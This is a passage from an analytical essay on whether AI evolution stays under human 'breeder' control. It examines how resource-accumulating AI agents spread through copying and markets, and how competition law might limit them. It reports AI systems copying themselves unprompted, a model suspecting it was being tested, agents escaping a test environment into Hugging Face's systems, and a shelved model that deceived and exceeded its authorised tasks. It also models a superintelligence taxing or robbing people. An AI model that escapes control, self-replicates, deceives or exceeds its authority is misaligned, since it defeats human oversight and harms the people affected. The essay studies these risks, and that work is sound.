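The last row matters most to the argument. Biologists usually define domestication by control over reproduction. A population is domesticated if people decide which animals breed, and it goes feral if the animals regain that choice. House cats are only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are domesticated by this definition. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and copying itself with slight variations.

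Breeders have selected many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and they often kill dogs that attack people. This breeding meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection as fully as selection among wolves does, but it has produced something close to the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions. They say he defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that follow only if nobody guides the selection.

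They don't claim that domesticated AI is safe. An army could have complete control over which systems are copied and select the most lethal, much as some breeders have selected dogs for viciousness. They also agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems escaped this control and competed for computing time and money over many generations, the survivors would probably seek dominance and resist being switched off.

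Their objection is strong against the prediction that AI systems will evolve a drive to dominate. Selection builds a new drive through many small changes in the same lineage, and it has little time to do this if engineers keep redesigning systems and borrowing features from one another. Making one existing variant more common than another is much simpler. It takes one round of selection, as in the first worked example, and the result would be the same whether a breeder or a bankruptcy court did the selecting.

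Some features that make AI evolution less Darwinian could even speed up such a shift. For example, if companies copy one another's budget policies, a successful policy can spread to agents that share no ancestor with the agent that first used it.

Limited variety in AI models would not prevent the shift either, because an owner can change how much an agent reinvests without changing the model. *We're not on track to explore the whole design space*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that computing costs and dependence on earlier choices will confine developers to a tiny fraction of the possible designs. The first superintelligence would then probably be a recognisable descendant of today's models, which is some reassurance about strange and ruthless designs.

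### What machine learning selects

The technologist Eric Drexler reaches a similar view in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), based on how developers build machine learning models. He describes developers as keeping the parameters that reduce errors on training tasks, the architectures that learn efficiently and the training procedures that reliably produce useful systems. They do not select at any level for a system's own survival. Even a failed intermediate version of a model carries information that improves the next version, unlike an animal that dies before it can reproduce.

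It is also hard to identify the individual that would survive, because one AI product may call on dozens of models for brief tasks, and many copies of a system can share what each learns. Drexler concludes that AI systems have no built-in tendency to acquire resources for their own use, although they can imitate the ambitious people in their training data. He compares AI development to breeding farm animals such as dairy cattle, which give far more milk than their wild ancestors did but depend on people to manage them.

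Drexler himself worries that developers will select systems for pleasing people, with harmful results, as happened with social media designed to hold users' attention. In a note, he also describes an exception that bears directly on accumulation, warning that economic pressures on "AI/corporate entities" could produce goal-directed or self-preserving behaviour.

An agent that runs a business fits this exception. Its bank account, customer list and trading record are part of its set-up, not the model's weights, so they can remain when the company replaces the model. Drexler may therefore be right about what training selects, while resource accumulation spreads as companies decide which set-ups to renew and expand.

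His proposal for organising AI work would limit this. Some systems would draw up plans, people would choose among them, and other systems would carry out specific tasks with limited authority and resources. An agent whose budget ended with its task would have nothing to reinvest. However, companies would have to pause work while people made those choices, and they might not want to if continuous operation earned more.

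### The exchange in PNAS

The dispute moved to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes two ways AI could evolve. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for selection and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from open competition without that control. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* equates the first with domestication and the second with going feral.

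In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry writes that both sides want more evolutionary thinking in the debate about AI risk and think the debate focuses too much on human-level intelligence. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Müller and colleagues also accept that breeder-like control makes a catastrophe less likely, but they doubt that people can keep that control.

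Müller and colleagues give two reasons, summarised in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. First, imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help systems escape it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Second, AI developers select for intelligence, and a more intelligent system may be better at deceiving people. Animal breeders never faced this problem, because the traits they selected did not help animals escape. The researchers conclude that human control over AI reproduction must be centralised and complete.

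A simple calculation shows how demanding this is. Suppose each escaped system makes $R$ copies in a generation and people find and delete a fraction $d$ of them. If only the surviving copies go on to reproduce, the escaped population shrinks only if

$$R(1-d) < 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad d > 1-\frac{1}{R}$$

If each system makes two copies, people must delete more than half of them, and if it makes 100, more than 99 per cent. So control does not have to be perfect to work at a given moment. But variants that copy themselves faster or hide better will become more common among the survivors, so control that was once sufficient may become insufficient.

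In *Domesticated, Not Feral*, a commentary published in PNAS in July, Boudry argued that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close AI is to a dangerous Darwinian regime. In a longer version on his blog, he explains that developers already use cycles of variation and selection to improve prompts and whole models, but that people set the benchmarks and control reproduction at every stage.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, respond that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because breeders of complex AI can test only its outward behaviour and may miss rare failures. If a system fails catastrophically once in a million tasks, a developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a failure. Users who give it 10 million tasks can expect about ten failures. Müller and colleagues add that making AI more useful makes it less controllable.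 They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being told to. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but argue that it could make an ecosystem scenario possible.

Boudry replied in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged animals by their outward traits for thousands of years, without knowing anything about genetics. The comparison is limited because an AI system, unlike a dog, may know that it is being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 suspected throughout a simulated year of business that it was in a test.

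Hidden failures are less of a problem for accumulation than for deception. An owner can calculate an agent's retention rate from a month's accounts, and the agent has no reason to hide it if the owner approves. Slight biases, such as a tendency to overestimate how much AI a company needs, are harder to spot, and this is the kind of bias that spreads in Ely and Szentes's market.

The evidence is mixed on whether more useful models are harder to control. GPT-6 Astra combined high earnings with good conduct, but several Claude models behaved better than their predecessors and earned less. If the link between usefulness and poor control varies between developers, they may be able to weaken it by changing how they train their models.

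Boudry also argues that AI systems do not deceive people in the biological sense. A deceptive moth's genes spread because the deception works, whereas a deployed language model's future spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. The history of GPT-4o suggests that this claim is too strong, because the model's warmth towards users affected how long OpenAI kept it in use and what its successors inherited. This history doesn't show that GPT-4o had an interest in surviving, which selection does not require.

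The two sides also disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle to argue that governments should prepare for the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that the principle ignores the benefits people forgo. He blames it for preventable deaths from fossil-fuel pollution in countries that rejected nuclear power, though he is open to a narrower rule against irreversible catastrophes. He also supports Müller and colleagues' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents into the wild. That ban would have almost no effect on lawful accumulation, since companies can copy resource-accumulating agents openly and on purpose.

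In a further letter to the journal, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators cannot use the distinction between the scenarios until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that covers both the model and the whole system around it. For lawful accumulation, such an assessment could record how many agents stay in use without review and how much of the spending on new agents is approved by other agents.

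### When breeders want accumulation

Even complete control over copying would not by itself stop the shift toward accumulation. Boudry, discussing fighting dogs in an article for Human Progress, writes that domesticated evolution depends on what breeders want. Some owners of AI agents will want income or growth.

Owners can choose which AI agents to copy, much as a dairy farmer chooses which cows to breed. An owner who wants income can copy the agents that earn the most and pay out all their earnings. If the owner instead wants a more valuable business in ten years, there is reason to copy the agents that reinvest their earnings successfully. Such an owner is deliberately selecting for agents that accumulate resources, and is doing nothing wrong by ordinary commercial standards.

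Deliberate breeding could also change a trait faster than selection that affects it only as a side effect. In the earlier example of correlated traits, accumulation would have risen twice as fast if buyers had selected for it directly, with the same strength, instead of for profit. Developers may have their own reasons to encourage accumulation. A developer that charges by the token earns more from an agent that keeps taking on work and hiring other agents than from one that finishes its job and stops.

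Domesticated populations can grow very large. According to Boudry and Friederich, people and their livestock make up more than 96 per cent of the total biomass of mammals. Livestock became so numerous because their reproduction served human purposes. Unlike cattle, which do not decide how to use a farm's land or money, AI agents are often built to make such decisions. A large population of domesticated agents could therefore direct a large share of the economy while people still owned it.

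OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows what developers currently select against. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed a report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. This largely fits the domestication Boudry and Friederich predicted, in which people try to weed out deceitful systems. But both reported faults concern rule-breaking, so a model that kept to its authorised tasks and gathered resources lawfully would have passed on both counts.

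Screening out rule-breakers might also reduce accumulation, if rule-breakers tend to retain more of their earnings. Suppose half of all agents retain 80 per cent of their earnings and half retain 20 per cent. A fifth of all agents break the rules, and three-quarters of these rule-breakers are high-retention agents. A developer removes every rule-breaker, and the remaining high-retention agents then leave 1.5 copies for every one left by the low-retention agents.

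| Stage | Rule-breakers | High-retention agents | Average retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 20% | 50% | 0.50 |
| After screening | 0% | 44% | 0.46 |
| One round of copying later | 0% | 54% | 0.52 |
| Ten rounds of copying later | 0% | 98% | 0.79 |

The screening delays the shift by less than one round. After the developer removes the rule-breakers, screening again has no effect unless new ones appear.

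Owners could also unintentionally select for AI agents that accumulate resources. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which breeders aim at a result, from unconscious selection, in which traits change unintentionally. According to *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection”*, Darwin gave unconscious selection a fundamental role in domestication because natural selection would inevitably continue in human-made surroundings.

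Suppose a company reviews its AI agents once a year and cancels those it can easily do without. An agent that handles all dealings with suppliers, sets prices and keeps records is expensive to replace, so it survives the review. A simpler agent that does its one job equally well may be cancelled. After several reviews, the remaining agents will hold more authority on average, even though no manager meant to favour authority. Antibiotic resistance arises in a similar way, because incomplete control leaves behind whatever is hardest to remove, but here the agents break no rules.

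None of this depends on selfish motives. Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao's 2026 paper in *Philosophy of Science* is titled *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*. Pilgrim and colleagues offer a small example of the title's claim. They compare the behaviour of the cheap, inaccurate agents in their token market to selfishness as Hendrycks describes it, although none of those agents was pursuing its own interest.

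Domestication is therefore a stronger objection to Hendrycks's prediction than to the argument about rule-abiding agents. People can stop accumulation by copying only agents that hand over what they earn, but whether they do depends on who gains from accumulation and who loses.

### Customers and regulators as breeders

Boudry and Friederich expect customers and regulators to do much of the selecting, and cite two encouraging precedents. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety and airlines that neglect it lose them. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures and led to expensive legal settlements, which contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy, although critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode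 safety standards.

Boudry and Friederich see two reasons why AI may be harder to regulate than nuclear reactors or aircraft, but they think neither would make selection favour selfishness. First, a nuclear regulator can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as the loss of coolant, whereas general-purpose AI could cause harm in many different ways. They reply that a system with many uses would have to pass many tests. Second, engineers understand reactors and aircraft far better than they understand AI models. Here they point out that early plant breeders succeeded with little idea of how inheritance worked.

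Customers have little reason to select against AI agents that lawfully accumulate resources, even when they can see the accumulation clearly. Airline passengers have a strong reason to choose a safer airline because they are the ones in danger, whereas the owner of an accumulating agent may become richer from the accumulation. If agents' combined share of the economy grows too large, everyone is harmed, but one owner's restraint would do almost nothing to prevent that.

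Nuclear safety is a closer comparison, because an accident harms people who never chose the power company. Public regulation protects them where customer choice would not. To protect people from AI agents' accumulation of resources in the same way, a regulator would have to limit growth or reinvestment, which the law now mostly allows.

### Agents that pay for themselves

Human control over copying partly depends on money. An agent that costs $1,000 a month to run stops when its owner stops paying, so a forgotten agent eventually disappears. If the agent earns $1,200 a month and pays its own bills, it keeps running even when its owner forgets about it. The owner can still shut it down, but has to do so deliberately.

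The agent may also be able to pay for copies. If its owner has given it standing permission to hire more agents, and five such agents together earn enough surplus each month to pay the first month's costs of a sixth, the group will grow by about 20 per cent a month and double in about four months. After two years, five agents would have become about 400, assuming there was enough work at the same price. Every copy would be lawful and authorised, but nobody would have decided that the business needed 400 agents.

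The formula for escaped systems also applies here. If the group grows by 20 per cent a month, $R$ is 1.2, so the owner would have to shut down more than one-sixth of the agents each month to stop the growth. Collecting the surplus would be much simpler and would end the growth at once.

This arrangement lies between the breeder and ecosystem scenarios. A person still owns the agents and set their original permissions, but the market determines which agents can afford to multiply. A company could keep this decision with people by requiring someone to approve each new agent, or by having permissions expire unless someone renewed them. Expiry would be particularly useful because a forgotten agent would once again stop.

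Self-funding agents may be some way off, because the AI-run businesses in Andon Labs' real-world test have all lost money. However, not every AI-run business would need to succeed, since the few that covered their costs would be the ones that lasted.

AI systems could also leave human control by breaking rules. In 2026, agents running on OpenAI models escaped a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rule-abiding agents would stay where their owners put them, and people could lose control over how many there are only if they stopped exercising it.

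Harris considers a future in which an AI system's traits depend on how well earlier AI systems designed and spread their descendants. Boudry and Friederich point out that this would not be blind selection, because intelligent systems would plan their successors. But planning helps people only if the planner shares their aims. A company's agent told to design the most profitable successor might give that successor a high retention rate for the same reasons a human breeder would, and do so more consistently.

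### Rivalry between developers

Competition limits developers' freedom to choose which AI systems to copy. In the example of correlated traits, buyers who penalised accumulation enough to keep it from rising gave up a quarter of the improvement in profit each round. A developer that did this alone would fall slightly further behind its rivals each round. A rule requiring its rivals to do the same would remove this disadvantage, except against developers in countries without the rule.

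OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while rivals were releasing new models, which shows that competition does not always stop a developer from holding a model back. But a deceptive model that exceeds its instructions can embarrass its developer and harm its customers, so OpenAI had commercial as well as ethical reasons to shelve it. It would be harder for a developer to hold back a lawful model over concern that its copies might together accumulate too many resources. The developer would lose sales, its customers would see nothing wrong with the model, and a competitor could offer them a similar one.

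Rivalry also gives more people the power to choose which AI systems are copied. Developers decide which models exist, but thousands of companies decide which agents to build from them and how much money each agent handles. Anyone who downloads an open model can copy it without asking its developer. Müller and colleagues want control over reproduction to be centralised, which would take many of these decisions away from the companies that now make them. A government could centralise the training of the largest models, which only a few developers can afford, more easily than the copying of prompts and budget policies. But a retention rate is usually part of a budget policy, so whoever controlled every large model might still be unable to control how much the agents built on them accumulate.

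## Rivalry between agents as a limit on accumulation

Competition from rivals can limit how much an agent accumulates even where no owner, developer or regulator does. Suppose an agent finds a cheaper way to keep small companies' accounts. Its 1,000 customers each pay $20 a month and cost $12 a month to serve, so it makes a profit of $8,000 a month. Other agents then copy the method and undercut one another until the price settles at $12.50. Even if the first agent keeps every customer, its profit falls to $500 a month, and the customers save the other $7,500.

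Rivalry lowers profits and leaves agents less to reinvest, so it also slows the shift towards agents that retain more. In the earlier example of growth at 5 and 3 per cent a period, the type that retained more took 239 periods to reach half of all wealth. If competition cut both types' returns to a tenth, that would take about 2,300 periods.

However, the rivals reduce the first agent's profit by copying it, and copies count as success in the selection argument. The agent stops getting richer while its design spreads. Whether the tendency to accumulate also spreads depends on what the rivals copy. They need the accounting method but not the retention rate, which they would copy only if they took over the whole set-up.

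Thin margins may favour agents that save. If a bad month costs $3,000, an agent that makes $500 a month and pays it all out has to close or ask its owner for money. One that has saved its profits for a year has $6,000, so it can cover the loss and keep operating. And although a rival can copy a prompt in seconds, some advantages are hard to copy, such as a five-year record of satisfied customers.

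### What falling AI prices show

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems, falls about 13-fold a year. Their analysis for Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

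The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66 per cent a quarter. Two years later, the rate is 32 per cent. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down. That fits the economic reply, but competition explains only part of the fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year, attributes it to better hardware and algorithms as well as economic forces.

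Buyers may have saved much less. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 posted prices with benchmark scores and found that the price of AI of constant quality fell by about half in a year. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer reasoning models write many more tokens for each task. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data substantially changed the measured rate of decline, though it barely changed the ranking of models.

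A falling price is weak evidence of who holds wealth. If the price of AI falls 13-fold while people use 20 times as much, total spending on it rises by about half. The customers who save money may also be agents. When a purchasing agent pays less for accounting, its principal owns the savings, but the agent may decide how to spend them.

Cheaper AI could also increase the number of agents. If an agent's running costs fell 13-fold from $1,000 a month, it would need to earn only $77 a month to cover them. Given Zhu's result, the cost of running agents on long tasks has probably fallen much more slowly, but any fall lets less profitable agents survive. More agents might then stay in business, with each earning less because of competition.

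### Why AI may not be a natural monopoly

Rivalry would protect customers less if one developer supplied everyone. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve a market more cheaply than several can. Because training a model is expensive but answering one more question is cheap, the largest supplier can spread its training costs over the most customers. The developer of a popular model might also collect more data for training.

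Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that training costs are not large relative to the market. They describe a developer that invests $1 billion in a model, spends another $5 billion running it and takes in more than $10 billion. A market of that size has room for several suppliers.

Competitors can also catch up for much less than the leader spent. OpenAI reported spending over $100 million to train GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a better one, V3, for just over $5 million. Critics object that this figure leaves out the research that made V3 possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now build a model like V3 for about $5 million.

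They give several reasons to expect this pattern to continue. The cost of training a model of a given quality halves about every eight months. Performance also rises slowly with computing power, so a developer with a far smaller budget may not be far behind. User data matters less now because developers improve models largely by training them on problems with checkable answers.

Evidence supports the view that rivals catch up quickly, at least on abilities that already exist. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less. A developer therefore cannot profit from one model for long. But leading developers can keep improving their models. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, points out that they also keep cutting the cost of each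 level of performance, which makes open models less of a threat than they appear.

An agent in the same position would need money for each new upgrade, so rivalry would still favor agents that keep their earnings, even though it would shorten each lead. If every advantage lasted about six months, an agent that had kept its earnings could buy the next upgrade, while one that had paid them out would have to persuade its owner to invest again.

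Goldstein and Salib sketch a future without monopoly in which the world economy grows by 10 per cent a year and reaches $672 trillion by 2045. Four AI companies have automated about 6 per cent of the economy, and each has $10 trillion in revenue. Competition has cut their profit margins to 1 per cent, roughly the same as American grocers', so each makes $100 billion in profit. Most of the gain goes to the rest of society, although a chip maker with a monopoly might capture it instead.

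In this future the companies keep about 0.06 per cent of world output as profit, while about 6 per cent passes through their systems. Goldstein and Salib still describe the companies as immensely powerful. Rivalry has removed most of what they could own, but it has not returned the work, or the decisions it involves, to people.

### A superintelligence with rivals

Could rivalry restrain a system that people could not punish? In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants human-owned zinc to make paperclips. If humans can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI buys the zinc. A rule-abiding agent would buy the zinc even without the threat of punishment.

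Thompson then removes the threat of punishment but adds other superintelligences nearby, each in control of its own area. If the local AI takes everything, people move some of their production to a rival's area. The local AI can avoid this by skimming, which means taking less and leaving people enough to make it worth staying. Let $S$ be what it gets from taking everything once, $s$ what it gets in each later period after people have left, and $T$ what it gets each period by skimming. With a discount factor of $\delta$, which is higher for a more patient AI, skimming pays if

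$$\frac{T}{1-\delta} \geq S + \frac{\delta s}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \delta(S-s) \geq S-T$$

Suppose that full theft brings 100 units once and 10 a period afterwards, while skimming brings 30 every period. The AI skims if its discount factor is at least 70/90, or about 0.78. At 0.9, skimming is worth 300 units in total and theft is worth 190. At 0.5, skimming is worth 60 and theft is worth 110, so the AI takes everything.

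The model assumes that people can move, that the rival AI will take less from them, that the AIs do not collude, and that one theft makes people leave permanently. It also assumes that the AI is patient, which Thompson thinks is likely because a system with backups has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future.

If there is nowhere to go, the same inequality can still protect people. They produce less after losing everything, so a patient AI taxes them instead of taking all they have. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure dictator has an "encompassing interest" in the country's output. The protection is limited, and Thompson accepts that the arrangement could amount to slavery, in which the AI feeds and educates people because they then produce more.

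It also depends on people being worth keeping. Thompson reasons that a superintelligence would leave zinc to humans, even if it could produce zinc better, because its time would be more valuable elsewhere. But if it could take over the mines and get 30 units a period from them without people, $s$ would equal $T$, and no amount of patience would make it hold back. The same problem arises if it has a better use for the land or electricity that people need.

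In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can then refuse to produce more than they need to live on unless the AI pays in advance. Paying is worthwhile if the AI's discount factor is at least the value of ignoring people divided by the value of trading with them. If ignoring people were worth 40 units and trading with them were worth 50, the discount factor would have to be at least 0.8.

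Thompson's argument is about whether people avoid ruin, and by that standard even a 30 per cent tax is a good result. It has much less bearing on what share of output AIs would take. If ten superintelligences each governed a tenth of the economy and skimmed 30 per cent, each would receive 3 per cent of total output, or 30 per cent between them. Someone who moved from one to another might pay a lower rate, but the tax would still go to an AI.

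### A billion small agents

Rivalry can therefore stop any one agent from becoming powerful while agents' combined share keeps growing. Suppose no agent ever directs more than $100,000, because new agents take any business beyond that. The number of agents starts at one million and grows by 20 per cent a year as people set up new ones, while the money that people direct for themselves starts at $10 trillion and grows by 3 per cent a year.

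| Year | Agents | Money each agent directs | Money all agents direct | Money people direct | Agents' combined share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | $100,000 | $0.1 trillion | $10 trillion | 1% |
| 10 | 6.2 million | $100,000 | $0.6 trillion | $13.4 trillion | 4% |
| 20 | 38 million | $100,000 | $3.8 trillion | $18.1 trillion | 18% |
| 30 | 237 million | $100,000 | $23.7 trillion | $24.3 trillion | 49% |
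| 40 | 1.5 billion | $100,000 | $147 trillion | $32.6 trillion | 82% |

No agent gets richer at any point, and each agent's share of the total shrinks. People direct more than three times as much money at the end as at the start, so this is relative disempowerment. The growth rates are invented, but the number of agents is not absurd. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models.

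The agents in this example need no profit, because their principals supply the money. Agents can also reach a large combined share by retaining what they earn, and competition does weaken this second route. If customers captured nearly all the gains and kept control of them, agents' holdings would grow slowly, both individually and as a group. But competition tends to remove unusually high profits and leave an ordinary return on capital, which an agent can reinvest.

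Competition that lowers prices could also encourage people to delegate more. A company that pays an agent $12.50 a month to keep its accounts, instead of $20, has more reason to hand over its purchasing too. Lower prices would then leave each agent poor but increase the share of decisions that agents make.

### Agents that want only to grow

Competition may also favour some aims over others. Most agents gather resources to use them for something, such as paying dividends or running a hospital. An agent that valued only growth and consumption would never have to set resources aside for another purpose. Writers on the long-term future sometimes call such values locust-like. Their usual example is a race to settle the galaxies, in which one side will burn nearly everything in a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. A competitor that wanted to live in that galaxy, or even to fill it with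 paperclips, would refuse to burn so much of it.

A business agent behaves much like a pure accumulator for as long as its owner withdraws no profit, even if growth is not one of the agent's goals.

The standard answer is that any patient agent can copy the winning strategy. A fund that wants to build hospitals can reinvest everything for a century, just as a pure accumulator would, and then build them. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls this the strategy-stealing assumption. The survival index supports it, since the index does not depend on what a trader eventually intends to buy.

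But some agents cannot delay their spending. A fund that exists to treat malaria has to buy medicine this year, because many of the patients will not be alive in a century. Suppose the fund and an agent that reinvests all its returns start with equal wealth, and both earn 5 per cent per period. If the fund spends two-fifths of its return, its share of their combined wealth falls from half to a third in 36 periods.

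Delay helps only if the contest eventually ends, because once the hospital fund starts building hospitals, it falls behind at the same rate as the malaria fund. It may also never start building. Over a century, its managers could come to value the size of the fund for its own sake, or an AI agent's instructions might lose the part about hospitals, as the farms in Chassang's simulation lost their commitment to sharing.

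If the courts protect its property, the malaria fund still grows by 3 per cent a period and can treat more patients every year, even as its share of the world's wealth shrinks. The smaller share matters if a richer agent can bid up the price of what the fund needs or influence the law that protects the fund's property. The security of property therefore matters to the case for copying the winner's strategy.

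A careful agent can also be at a disadvantage because it spends money checking whether its plans hurt anyone, testing whether its copies still share its aims, and protecting people who contribute nothing to its growth. If all the competing agents follow the rules, none gains by lying or stealing, which removes one of the largest advantages a careless agent could have. But a careless agent still saves money by skipping those checks and protections, because the law rarely requires a company to make sure that its next agent has the same values as the last.

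Copying fails most seriously where attack is cheaper than defence. If a $1,000 weapon can destroy a $1 million factory, an agent that wants to keep its factories must spend heavily to protect them, while one that cares only about winning has less to lose. Optimists about space reply that the distances would favour whoever arrived first, since defending a galaxy might take a small fraction of its resources. Others think the most productive structures could be easy targets. Lawful agents would face milder contests, such as patent suits that cost the defendant more than the plaintiff.

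A world of pure accumulators might still contain some things people value. Its agents would need intelligence and technology, and perhaps cooperation, but it is unknown whether they would have consciousness or pleasure. Competition would not necessarily produce such agents, because somebody must first build one or let one arise. But once these agents were rich, markets would offer little protection against them, because sellers serve whoever has money.

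### Agreements and competition law

Agreements work best when competition leaves everyone worse off. Two owners might each prefer to take dividends but leave the profits with their agent because the other does, like the households that compete to save in Maresca's model. A shared limit on retention would suit both, if each could check the other's accounts.

An owner who wants only growth has no reason to sign an agreement that limits it. A government would have to limit such an owner's agents itself, by capping their holdings or forbidding people to create them. That power would be dangerous because officials could use it to protect established companies from newcomers or to suppress groups whose influence they disliked, and a mistaken limit could stop useful experiments along with harmful ones.

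Competition law is a more familiar tool. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* considers how it applies to refusals to supply rivals, contracts that stop customers from buying elsewhere, and sales that tie one product to another. The paper also proposes closer scrutiny of mergers between companies at different stages of the supply chain, and rules to keep suppliers of computing power neutral between customers. If these failed, the last resorts would be to nationalise the supply of computing power or tax monopoly.

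Legal scholars disagree about whether AI needs antitrust intervention yet. Barnett (2026) sees little basis for it in generative AI at this stage, because large platforms face competition from one another and from specialised developers. The LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and artificial intelligence* warns that a cloud company with its own models could favour its own services, and that monopolies raise political and security concerns as well as economic ones.

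Goldstein and Salib would do nothing for now, even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that innovation is highest when companies face enough competition to keep improving but not so much that they cannot profit from their improvements. Regulating AI developers like water companies, with official prices and quality standards, would make the state guess which kind of research will succeed. Goldstein and Salib prefer to spread the gains through taxes and ordinary regulation.

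Competition law could considerably limit how much an individual agent accumulates. Merger rules could stop a rich agent's owner from buying the rivals that would otherwise copy it, and rules against exclusive contracts could help customers leave. The law would be less effective against agents that follow one another's prices without an agreement.

Competition law does much less to limit agents' combined share. If one agent directed 10 per cent of an economy's money and a court split it into ten equal competitors, agents would still direct 10 per cent. The law could even obstruct a private solution, because companies that agreed to limit their agents' growth might look like a cartel restricting output. They would probably need a statute allowing the agreement. A regulator enforcing a limit on the total would have to add up the money that all agents direct, whoever owns them, whereas competition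 authorities usually look for power in particular firms or groups of firms.
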